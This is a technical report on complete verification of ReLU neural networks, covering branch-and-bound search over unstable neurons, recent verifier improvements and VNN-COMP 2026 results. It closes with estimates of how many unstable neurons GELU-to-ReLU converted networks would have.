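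Each split fixes at least one unstable neuron as active or inactive, so no chain of splits can be longer than U. Once every neuron is fixed, no relaxation is needed, and solving a linear program either proves the property for that branch or gives a counterexample.

Xu and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails if the verifier relies on simple bound propagation alone. Suppose one subproblem requires x1 − x2 ≤ 0 for one neuron and x1 − x2 ≥ 1 for another. No input satisfies both, but a method that bounds the output over the original square of inputs may not detect this. It could be left with a negative bound, no neuron to split and no counterexample. Their verifier therefore solves a linear program to check for such contradictions, but only when necessary.

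### The worst case and why practice is often better

U unstable neurons have up to 2^U combinations of states, about a billion for U = 30. Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result mentioned in the first section. If we know which neurons are active at a counterexample, we can confirm it with one linear program, so the hard part is finding the right combination.

Actual searches are often much shorter than the worst case. The small MNIST network had about 121 unstable neurons per image, which allows more than 10^36 combinations of active and inactive states. Tjeng and colleagues' solver explored an average of 1.9 nodes of its search tree, and none on at least half of the images.

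The main reason is pruning. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes the search as a binary tree, with the original problem at the root and two branches for each split. If a bound proves the property after k splits, the verifier can skip the up to 2^(U−k) combinations below that point, so a good bound near the root can eliminate almost all of the search.

Many combinations also contain no inputs. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron changes state along a straight line, and ten lines divide a square into at most 56 pieces, far fewer than the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of states. This helps with networks that have few inputs, such as ACAS Xu with its five, but it helps little when the input is an image with thousands of values.

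The amount of work also depends on the property being verified. In the running example, y ≥ −0.5 follows from the relaxed bound of 0 without any split, while y ≥ 0.5 needs one, even though h2 is equally unstable in both cases. Properties that hold by a wide margin can be easy to verify even when U is large. The number of unstable neurons limits the maximum size of the search, and the tightness of the bounds relative to the margin determines how much of the search the verifier has to carry out.

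### Running times and the number of unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues compared verification times for several MNIST classifiers, again with pixel changes of up to 0.1. Some classifiers were trained with certified training, which includes computed worst-case bounds in the training loss, and others with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes.

| Network | Training | Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Time per image (mean) |
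|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 | certified, different method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

A network's total size is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as either of them, yet it took only a third as long as the slower one.

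The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain verification time, however. The single-layer network has slightly fewer of them than the large convolutional network but took nearly seven times as long, and even that understates the difference because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on about 16% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues report that verification time also depends on how many wrong labels the bounds can rule out before the solver runs. The verifier eliminated nearly seven of the ten possible labels on average for the large convolutional network and none for the single-layer network. The number eliminated also depends on how tight the bounds are.

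Comparing five networks trained with different methods can show only a correlation between the number of unstable neurons and the length of the search. Certified training makes neurons stable, but it also makes the network more robust and its bounds tighter, and any of these effects could shorten the search.

### Destabilizing neurons without changing the function

A more direct test adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) does this with a tool called ReluSplitter, which uses the identity t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). The tool picks a stable neuron with pre-activation h and a number τ strictly between the bounds on h. Two new neurons compute ReLU(h − τ) and ReLU(τ − h), and a third subtracts the second output from the first, adds τ and applies ReLU.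 The result always equals ReLU(h), but the first two neurons are unstable because h can lie on either side of τ.

In the running example, we can replace the stable neuron h1 with three neurons, using τ = 3. The first two are ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(−x1 − x2), whose inputs both have bounds [−2, 2], and the third computes their difference plus 3. The network still computes the same function, but U rises from one to three. The proof also becomes longer. After a split on h2, the relaxation's lower bound on y in the active case drops from 1 to 0, so the verifier has to split again.

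Li and Nguyen applied the tool to instances from four competition benchmarks that verifiers could originally solve within one or two minutes. Splitting neurons also makes a network larger, so they built a control version of each instance with the same extra neurons arranged to remain stable, which means that any difference in running time between the two versions cannot be due to size.

On MNIST_FC, a benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers, all four verifiers took longer on the destabilized instances than on the controls. The extra time averaged 5.3 to 11.5 times the original running time, depending on the verifier. The medians were lower, between 0.02 and 3 times, because many of the originals were so easy that start-up took up most of the running time. On two benchmarks of convolutional networks, 55 runs on destabilized instances timed out. Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute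 limit, and only 7 finished. Ladner and colleagues include ReluSplitter instances among the benchmarks of the 2026 competition.

This is good evidence that unstable neurons cause longer running times, since the function and the property did not change. It does not show how much of the increase comes from the number of cases and how much from looser bounds, because the tool affects both. The two new neurons are never active at the same time, but the relaxation ignores this because it treats them separately. Ordinary unstable neurons may slow verification less.

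The effect nearly disappeared in one case, when α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2024 and 2025, ran on ACAS Xu. The average difference there was only 0.06 times the original running time. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) mention in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* that α,β-CROWN splits the input region itself when a network has few inputs. That probably explains the exception, since such a search does not branch on neurons. With five inputs, halving each range creates 32 boxes, but an image with 784 pixels would produce 2^784, so splitting the input region is of little use for image classifiers.

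### What recent verifiers gain

Much of the progress since 2020 has come from processing each case faster. Xu and colleagues replaced most linear programs with bound propagation on a GPU, handled many subproblems at once and tuned the slopes α to tighten the bounds. Their verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic branch-and-bound search with linear programs and up to 3 times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time. These changes reduce the time per case but do not change U.

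Other methods stabilize neurons during the search. Each split restricts the remaining inputs, so a neuron unstable over the whole region may be stable in a subproblem. Duong and colleagues' verifier, VeriStable, looks for such neurons by solving small optimization problems, prioritizing neurons with a bound close to zero. They tested it on 51 hard MNIST problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The verifier it builds on solved 4, and adding stabilization alone raised this to 6. Running branches in parallel without stabilization solved 14, adding stabilization raised this to 38, and adding restarts as well raised it to 48.

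Stabilization therefore helped most when combined with parallel search. The comparison with other tools is less impressive than the twelvefold gain suggests. α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same problems, even though the researchers had excluded every problem that it or another leading verifier could solve within 200 seconds. On the four existing competition benchmarks in the study, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

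A simple way to exploit a split is to recompute all the network's bounds afterwards, but this is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where it can take 10 seconds per subproblem. The paper's method uses the constraints from earlier splits to shrink the box of possible inputs, then re-evaluates stored linear bounds over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. The tighter bounds can stabilize some neurons in that subproblem and narrow the triangles of the others. In the best cases, the number of subproblems fell by 96%.

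*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, a method that reuses proofs across the search tree. If the verifier has proved the property for all inputs at which two particular neurons are inactive, no counterexample can have both inactive. BICCOS adds this fact as a linear constraint in the rest of the tree and tries to reduce the number of neurons it involves, since a constraint on fewer neurons rules out more cases. It can generate hundreds of useful constraints in one run. The verifier then has fewer combinations of neuron states to examine, although the unstable neurons remain unstable.

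Two papers from July 2026 present methods that spend more computation on deciding what to split. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two successive splits for a shortlist of neurons before choosing one. They do this only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice wastes the most computation. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, this raised the number of solved instances from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark of neuron activation patterns. The gain was sensitive to the settings, as changing one depth parameter from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the total to 36.

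In α,β-CROWN, the same idea made verification between 15% and 24% faster on average for instances that needed a search, but solved only two more instances across six sets of image classifiers. There was less to gain because α,β-CROWN's existing rule already simulates one split ahead.

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) have the verifier simulate splits before the search by trying both states of every unstable neuron. If one state is impossible, the neuron is stable and U falls by one. If fixing one neuron forces the state of another, the verifier records the connection and uses it later to close subproblems. In Marabou, the number of properties proved within 20 minutes rose from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu and from 102 to 137 on MNIST.

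The gains in α,β-CROWN were again small, between one and four additional proofs per benchmark. On one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. Time falls proportionally less than the number of subproblems, partly because a GPU processes many of them together and partly because finding the connections also takes time.

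If each additional unstable neuron doubled the work, Clip-and-Verify's best result, a 25-fold reduction in subproblems, would offset the work added by between four and five more neurons. The reduction from 9,096 to 2,652 subproblems would offset fewer than two. Pruning makes real searches grow more slowly, so the actual numbers may be higher. But a converted network with hundreds more unstable neurons than current benchmarks would need much tighter bounds, or training that reduces U before the search begins.

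## What sizes of ReLU network complete verifiers finish today

The best evidence on what complete verifiers can finish comes from VNN-COMP, because its organisers run every tool on the same problems and machines of equal cost. In the July 2026 results, the leading tools settle every property for some networks with tens of millions of parameters but fail to settle a fifth of the properties for others with under four million. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier could finish with a converted network.

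### How the competition works

Researchers propose the benchmarks, and the participating teams vote on which ones enter the main ranking. In 2026 the main ranking covered 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and 13 tools took part. Each team chose one of three types of cloud machine. The eight highest-ranked tools ran on the same type, which has 32 virtual processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10G GPU.

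On each benchmark, the organisers set the best tool's points to 100 and scale the others in proportion. A set of 12 control problems therefore counts as much as a set of 1,080 sentence-classifier problems, which makes the solved instances on each benchmark more informative here than the overall ranking. Tools must supply a counterexample when they report a violation, but they do not yet have to supply anything others can check when they report a proof. Many teams also tune their tools to the benchmarks, so results on a new network may be worse than the published ones.

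α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%. Second was Vibecheck, with 3,108, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, nearly half. It found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but only 544 proofs against 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which explains some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that complete search matters mainly for proofs.

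### Results for ReLU networks

The table covers benchmarks with piecewise linear networks. It lists the average time limit per instance and the results of the tool that solved the most instances.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proofs | Counter-examples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 layers, 300 neurons | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 (100%) |
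| TLL Verify Bench | fully connected, mostly zero weights | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| ReluSplitter | fully connected and convolutional | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to 3,072 | 3 min | 96 | 24 | 120 of 120 (100%) |
| CORA | 7 layers of 250 neurons | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 152 of 180 (84%) |
| MetaRoom | convolutional, 4 or 6 layers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 99 of 100 (99%) |
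| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional, 7 layers | not listed | 3,072 or more | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, 19 or 21 layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet, 19 layers | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 178 of 200 (89%) |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional, 16 layers | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 (100%) |

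The solved share combines proofs with counterexamples, which are often much easier to find. On the CORA benchmark, the best tool solved 152 instances, 127 of them by finding counterexamples. Of the 53 instances where it found no counterexample, it proved 25, or 47%. The corresponding share is 55% for Challenging Certified Training, 76% for CIFAR-100 and 86% for TinyImageNet. Some unsettled properties may be false, so these figures may understate the share of true properties the tools can prove. They are still a better measure than the solved share for someone who wants assurance about a network.

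The CORA result is especially relevant to a converted MLP because the benchmark includes networks trained in the ordinary way as well as ones trained to be easier to verify. Each network has 1,750 hidden neurons, far fewer than the ResNets. SuperSimple proved 21 of the properties without splitting, and half a minute of search added only four more.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also solved nearly the same number of instances, with 160 and 158 on CIFAR-100 and 177 and 178 on TinyImageNet. This suggests that the unsolved instances do not merely reflect one team's implementation, although the tools use similar techniques, so their results are not independent confirmation. The networks have hardly grown. Kaulen and colleagues list the same parameter ranges for 2025 for every benchmark in the table except Challenging Certified Training, which is new.

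### Why parameter count misleads

A verifier splits on neurons rather than parameters. A convolutional layer uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can have far more neurons than parameters. VGGNet16's first layer has 1,792 parameters but about 3.2 million neurons. Its first fully connected layer has about 103 million parameters, three quarters of the network's total, but only 4,096 neurons.

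Some properties are also easier to verify than others. The VGGNet16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of three by three pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 neurons. The other 3.2 million neurons in that layer have fixed outputs, though the affected area grows in later layers. The 18 proofs show that verifiers can handle a network of this size, but not that they can prove robustness for VGGNet16 when every pixel may change by a substantial amount.

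MetaRoom's input regions are also very small. Its networks recognise objects in a room, and the properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Each pixel may vary only as much as such a movement would change it. These small regions probably explain much of the 99% success rate for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

The largest networks in TLL Verify Bench have 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Each combines a chosen number of linear functions, at most 64, by taking minima and maxima. The benchmark's proposer stacked the separate paths into large matrices of mostly zeros to suit tools that accept only fully connected networks. Despite its size, each network computes a fairly simple function on a square. Even SobolBox, which samples inputs and cannot give sound proofs, answered all 32 instances correctly.

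The ResNets are better evidence, since they have thousands of inputs and every pixel may change. The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same architecture as the standard ResNet-18, which researchers have converted from GELU to ReLU with little loss of accuracy. However, the CIFAR-100 network's developers trained it with CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds. This training tends to produce weights for which the verifier's bounds are tight. The benchmark therefore shows that the architecture itself is not an obstacle, but a converted ResNet-18 with the same layers could be much harder to verify because conversion includes no such training.

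Small networks can also be hard. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, and its network has six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties within time limits that averaged 27 seconds. PyRAT, which was developed at the French research institute CEA-List and came third overall, found eight counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

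### How the choice of instances affects the results

Benchmark designers often remove easy instances, which makes verifiers look weaker than they would on randomly chosen inputs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both ResNet benchmarks and discarded every image that basic CROWN could prove robust. SuperSimple's results are consistent with this, since it found 33 and 35 counterexamples on the two benchmarks but no proofs. The best tools therefore solved 80% and 89% of the instances left after filtering, and would solve a higher share of all test images.

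Challenging Certified Training shows how much the choice of images can change the share that a verifier solves. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. Images that a network misclassifies need no search, and excluding them raises the share of timeouts to about 8%. The designer then picked ten images per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of this selection.

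In the full runs, wider networks were not always harder to verify. For CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, the timeout rate was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. With changes of up to 8/255, both rates were about 1.3%. Timeouts probably fell because the developers trained each network for the input region they meant to verify, and training for larger changes restricts the network more. That training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from about 84% to 57%.

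For converted networks, these selection effects work in opposite directions. A randomly chosen image is probably easier to verify than a typical benchmark image, but a network without verification-friendly training is probably harder to verify than a typical benchmark network. The competition results do not show which effect is larger.

### Problems with known answers

For most competition instances, nobody knows the right answer until a tool finds a proof or a counterexample. If every tool times out, the property could be true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that is hard to find. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this ambiguity by constructing networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument. They ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, with a limit of ten minutes per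 instance and no GPU. The table shows how many of the 168 instances with ReLU networks were proved by each of four verifiers.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region collapses to a point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Changes shrink at every layer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Paired convolutional channels | 46 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 34 |
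| Smallest margin at a corner of the region | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| Region almost as large as possible | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 |

In the first construction, each input x passes through t + max(0, a − x) + max(0, x − b), where the interval from a to b contains every allowed value of x. The result is always t, so the layers after this step receive a constant. Troxell and colleagues attached networks with up to 50 layers after it, and all four verifiers finished in less than six seconds on average. Extra layers and parameters add little verification time when the input they receive is constant.

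By contrast, the last construction uses small networks, with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each, so at most 200 neurons in total. Troxell and colleagues used a MILP solver to calculate the smallest change that alters the label, then set the input region to between half and more than 99.9% of that size. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 12 of the 31 instances. A leading verifier can therefore fail on a tiny network if the property holds only narrowly. However, the MILP solver had already found the exact limit for every one of these networks, so at least one exact method can handle them.

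The paired neurons are designed to loosen the bounds. The two pre-activations in each pair always add up to the same positive number, so either can be negative, but not both. The relaxation doesn't capture this connection, as with ReluSplitter's extra neurons. With up to 128 pairs, PyRAT solved all 14 instances and Marabou solved two. The number of unstable neurons was the same for every tool, so the difference comes from how each one computes bounds and searches.

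Troxell and colleagues also looked for measurable features that predict timeouts, and rejected both parameter count and number of layers. They found that parameter count does not separate easy large networks from hard small ones. The share of unstable neurons was more useful, but it had little effect when the margin between the correct label and the others depended on only a few inputs. On Oval21, an older benchmark of convolutional networks, they found a group of seven instances that at most two of the five verifiers could settle. In all seven, the margin was sensitive to the equivalent of more than 1,000 separate input values.

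Every property in the 225 instances is true, so any reported violation is an error. Marabou reported five violations, NeuralSAT two and a fifth verifier, nnenum, one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances when the input region was almost as large as possible. In a separate test with false properties, Troxell and colleagues found a more serious bug that led one verifier to report a proof where a counterexample existed. Its developers have since fixed the bug. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN received one penalty in the main ranking, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The best tools run out of time much more often than they give a wrong answer.

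### Practical limits

The best-supported limit is on the number of inputs that vary. When about six or fewer vary, verifiers can prove properties over large regions, sometimes over every state in which a system may operate. They can divide such a region into small boxes, and the number of neurons then matters less. The 2026 competition had four ReLU benchmarks of this kind: ACAS Xu, TLL Verify Bench, LSNC-ReLU and a set of safety certificates for controllers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 310 instances. Few converted networks will have so few inputs, since researchers mostly convert networks that process images or text.

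Complete verifiers can handle networks with thousands of varying inputs only for small regions around a given input. In the image benchmarks with certified training, each pixel may change by between 1/255 and 8/255 of its full range. Competition properties that cover more varied images usually rely on a second network to generate them from a handful of numbers, so the verifier again has few inputs to consider. These benchmarks are strong evidence of where verifiers succeed but weaker evidence of where they must fail, because designers seldom propose benchmarks that no tool can solve.

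For a fixed network, a larger input region can only add unstable neurons, but does not always make verification harder. A very large region often contains a counterexample that a quick search finds, and a very small one may need no splitting. The hard cases are near the largest region for which the property still holds, as with the networks of at most 200 neurons. The region size a verifier can handle therefore depends on how robust the network is, so a limit measured on one network does not apply to another.

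The evidence on depth is mixed. Verifiers succeed on ResNets of about 20 layers if they were trained with a verifier's bounds, but prove fewer than half of the unrefuted properties for the seven-layer networks in the CORA benchmark. The short time limit accounts for some of that difference. Depth matters mainly because bounds usually loosen with each layer, at a rate that depends on the weights. None of these benchmarks isolates how many layers an ordinarily trained network can have before verification becomes impractical.

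The number of unstable neurons matters most for conversion, but the competition does not report it. The total number of neurons gives an upper limit, which is 300 for ACAS Xu and 1,750 for CORA. In other experiments, where unstable neurons were counted directly, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, which predates the current GPU tools, needed about two minutes per image for a network with an average of 546, and the largest paired constructions contain at least 256. There is therefore good evidence that complete verifiers can handle a few hundred unstable neurons, provided the property does not hold too narrowly. The ResNets may have many more, but verifiers' high success rates on them depend on unusually tight bounds, so these results give little reason to expect similar success on a converted network with thousands.

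## How many unstable neurons a converted network is likely to have

Nobody seems to have published a count of unstable neurons for the same network before and after conversion, or run a complete verifier on both versions. Pérez-Corral and colleagues leave verification tests of their converted networks to future work. Somani's proofs don't provide a count either, because they cover one prompt at a time, so every neuron has a single pre-activation with a known sign, and the only continuous changes they allow enter after the last activation function. The number can therefore only be estimated, based on how conversion affects pre-activations and on counts for similar ReLU networks.

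### What conversion does to pre-activations

Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted the pre-activations of Falcon and Llama before and after conversion. The distributions hardly changed shape over 30 billion tokens of fine-tuning, so one can predict before fine-tuning how many zeros the converted model will have. Feed-forward activations are about 94% zeros in converted Falcon and 62% in converted Llama, mainly because the original models' distributions already differed.

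Shvetsov and colleagues measured the share of negative pre-activations before and after one epoch of fine-tuning with ReLU. It rose from 63% to 70% in the MLP and from 71% to 74% in MaxViT-Tiny, and stayed at 58% in the ResNet. They infer from this that conversion barely changes the weights, but the published results do not compare the weights directly. Another table in the paper lists 43% for a GELU ResNet with nearly the same accuracy, so the ResNet's share is uncertain.

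Both studies show where pre-activations lie on typical inputs. Stability also depends on how far each pre-activation can move within the input region, which neither study measured. But the weights largely determine that movement, so if conversion barely changes them, the movement probably changes little too. The converted network would then be about as stable as the original, which wasn't trained for stability. The best available stand-in is therefore an ordinarily trained ReLU network of the same architecture. For the MLP, the two have similar shares of negative pre-activations: 70% after conversion and 71% when trained with ReLU from scratch.

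Even if a high share of neurons output zero, many of them may be unstable. A neuron with a pre-activation of −0.05 outputs zero for the original image, but a small change to the image may make its pre-activation positive.

### Estimating the unstable share

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is z at the centre of the input region and can move by up to r in either direction. The neuron is unstable if z lies between −r and r. If z is roughly normally distributed across neurons, with mean m and standard deviation 1, the unstable share is Φ(r − m) − Φ(−r − m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as in GELU. The table shows this share for four means.

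| | m = 0 | m = −0.5 | m = −1 | m = −1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off at the central input | 50% | 69% | 84% | 95% |
| Unstable, r = 0.1 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Unstable, r = 0.5 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| Unstable, r = 1 | 68% | 62% | 48% | 27% |
| Unstable, r = 2 | 95% | 93% | 84% | 66% |

The converted MLP of Shvetsov and colleagues is close to the second column, and Falcon is close to the last. A lower mean reduces the number of unstable neurons, but by less than you would expect from the share of zeros. With a mean of −1 and r = 1, 84% of the neurons output zero at the central input, yet nearly half of all neurons are unstable.

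Real pre-activations are not exactly normal, and r differs between neurons, but Llama gives a rough check on the scale. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimate that moving ReLU's threshold from 0 to 1 would raise the share of zeros to 95%, so about a third of the pre-activations lie between 0 and 1. A normal distribution that matches both figures has a standard deviation of about 0.75. With that distribution, a movement of 0.1 would make about 10% of the neurons unstable.

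### How the range grows with width and depth

The estimate depends mostly on r, which is easy to calculate in the first layer. If each input can change by up to ε, the pre-activation can change by up to r, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. It changes this much when every input change moves it in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has d inputs of typical size 0.5 and normally distributed random weights with standard deviation w. Then r is about 0.8 · w · d · ε. For an ordinary image, the inputs' contributions mostly cancel, so the typical size of the pre-activation is about 0.5 · w · √d. This makes r about 1.6 · ε · √d times that size.

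For a fully connected layer on 784 pixels, this gives r = 0.45 at ε = 0.01 and r = 4.5 at ε = 0.1. For a convolution over a 3 × 3 patch of a colour image, which has 27 inputs, r is about 0.07 at ε = 2/255. Trained weights respond more strongly to real images than random weights do, so r is probably lower in trained networks.

The square-root effect of width carries over to deeper layers only to the extent that the changes in the incoming neurons can push a neuron's input in the same direction. Usually they cannot all do so, because they come from the same change to the image. True ranges can still grow with depth, since ordinary training does nothing to stop a layer from amplifying small changes. Computed bounds grow faster, because interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between neurons.

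A rotation shows how interval bounds can become too wide. If two numbers each lie in [−1, 1] and we rotate the pair by 45 degrees and then back, we get the original pair, still in [−1, 1]. After the first rotation, each number lies in [−1.41, 1.41]. Interval arithmetic then treats the two as independent and gives [−2, 2] after the second. Ten round trips give [−1,024, 1,024], although the numbers are the same as at the start. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this growth is exponential for linear layers that only rotate or reflect their input.

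*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates how loose interval bounds are for networks with random weights. In a two-layer linear network with 500 neurons in the middle, the true range is about 5.6% as wide as the interval bound. This ratio falls with the square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. It is about 1.4 times higher for wide ReLU networks, but with 256 neurons in the middle, the interval bound is still about nine times as wide as the true range.

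Verifiers reduce this error with tighter methods. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* compares counts of unstable neurons for an MNIST network with three ReLU layers and pixel changes of up to 0.1. An exact verifier found averages of 61, 185 and 32 in the three layers, while simple interval arithmetic gave 61, 188 and 70. The interval count was more than double the exact count in the third layer, but only 15% higher in total. The error can build up over more layers in a deeper network. Each neuron counted as unstable also makes later neurons more likely to be counted as unstable, because the verifier has to relax it, which loosens their bounds.

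### Counts for ordinarily and adversarially trained networks

The most useful published figures come from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual loss, then fine-tuned copies with adversarial training. They ran α,β-CROWN on 200 test images per network, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 and a limit of three minutes each.

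| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stable neurons | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, 165,000 parameters | ordinary | 77.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| C1 | adversarial | 69.6% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| C2, 338,000 parameters | ordinary | 80.6% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| C2 | adversarial | 74.4% | 39.4% | 28.5% |
| C3, 2.5 million parameters | ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C3 | adversarial | 77.8% | 17.0% | 1.0% |

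Judging by its layer sizes, C3 has 62,464 ReLUs. Nearly all of them were unstable after ordinary training, and about 52,000 were unstable after adversarial training. Under the estimate with mean zero, the networks behave as if r were about 2 for the ordinarily trained C1 and C2, above 3 for the ordinarily trained C3, and 0.66 for the adversarially trained C1.

The ordinary networks had low proof rates partly because of instability and partly because many of the properties were false. Ordinary networks are easy to fool with changes of this size. The reported running times imply that about 30% of the runs timed out and nearly all the others found a counterexample. For a converted network, a complete verifier would likewise probably find many counterexamples, time out on some properties and prove hardly any.

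Stability also falls quickly as the region grows. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained C1 adversarially for changes of up to 8/255 and found that 76% of its neurons were stable at 2/255, 40% at 4/255, 16% at 6/255 and 6% at 8/255. If r had grown in proportion to the region, a normal distribution with mean zero that matches the first figure would have given 54%, 36% and 23% for the other three. The faster fall is consistent with the feedback between unstable neurons and loose bounds, although differences between layers may also contribute. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) also reports more unstable neurons when the region is larger or the margin is smaller.

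Adversarially trained MNIST networks have a much smaller share of unstable neurons. In the small convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues, 546 of 4,804 neurons (11%) are unstable at ε = 0.1. Liu and colleagues found 15% for the same architecture and region. But Tjeng and colleagues also penalized large weights during training, which directly reduces r, and MNIST digits tolerate much larger changes than CIFAR-10 photographs. Neither result is strong evidence about a network converted after ordinary training.

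The method in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) deletes neurons that are always off and merges those that are always on into a smaller number, without changing the network's output on the region. The remaining neurons include all the unstable ones and some merged ones, so their number is an upper limit on the unstable count. For an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons and no defence against adversarial inputs, an average of 992 of the 1,536 neurons remained, or 65%. Tighter bounds reduced the average to 901.

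These figures may be lower than for randomly chosen properties, because Zhong and colleagues discarded every property known to be false. Some of their labels also look doubtful. For example, they list a CIFAR-10 network called C_WideKW, with only 567 of its 6,244 neurons remaining, as having no defence. But Tjeng and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with exactly 6,244 ReLUs that was trained with a certified training method by Kolter and Wong, and "KW" probably stands for their initials.

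The number of unstable neurons can differ widely even between networks with the same architecture. Zhong and colleagues' C_ConvBig has as many ReLUs as C3 and was also trained adversarially, but at most 6,495 of its neurons were unstable, compared with about 52,000 in C3. The studies differ in how the networks were trained and how the properties were chosen. The share of unstable neurons in one network is therefore only a rough guide to the share in another.

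### Estimates for three converted networks

Pérez-Corral and colleagues converted networks with known architectures, so one can count the ReLUs and apply the estimate. The MLP has 1,024 ReLUs if all four of its 256-neuron layers are hidden layers. The usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18 has about 557,000, and DeiT-Tiny has about 1.8 million in its feed-forward blocks at the standard resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. These totals assume standard designs. The ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which shrinks the image in its first layers, would have only about 47,000 on CIFAR images, but the reported 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that the converted network is the larger version.

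| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, r = 0.1 | Unstable, r = 1 | Unstable, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1,024 | 80 | 700 | 980 |
| ResNet-18 | 557,000 | 44,000 | 380,000 | 532,000 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 1.8 million | 145,000 | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |

All the counts of unstable neurons are estimates that assume a mean of zero, and a mean of −0.5 would lower them by 3% to 12%. The DeiT-Tiny counts also leave out attention and normalization.

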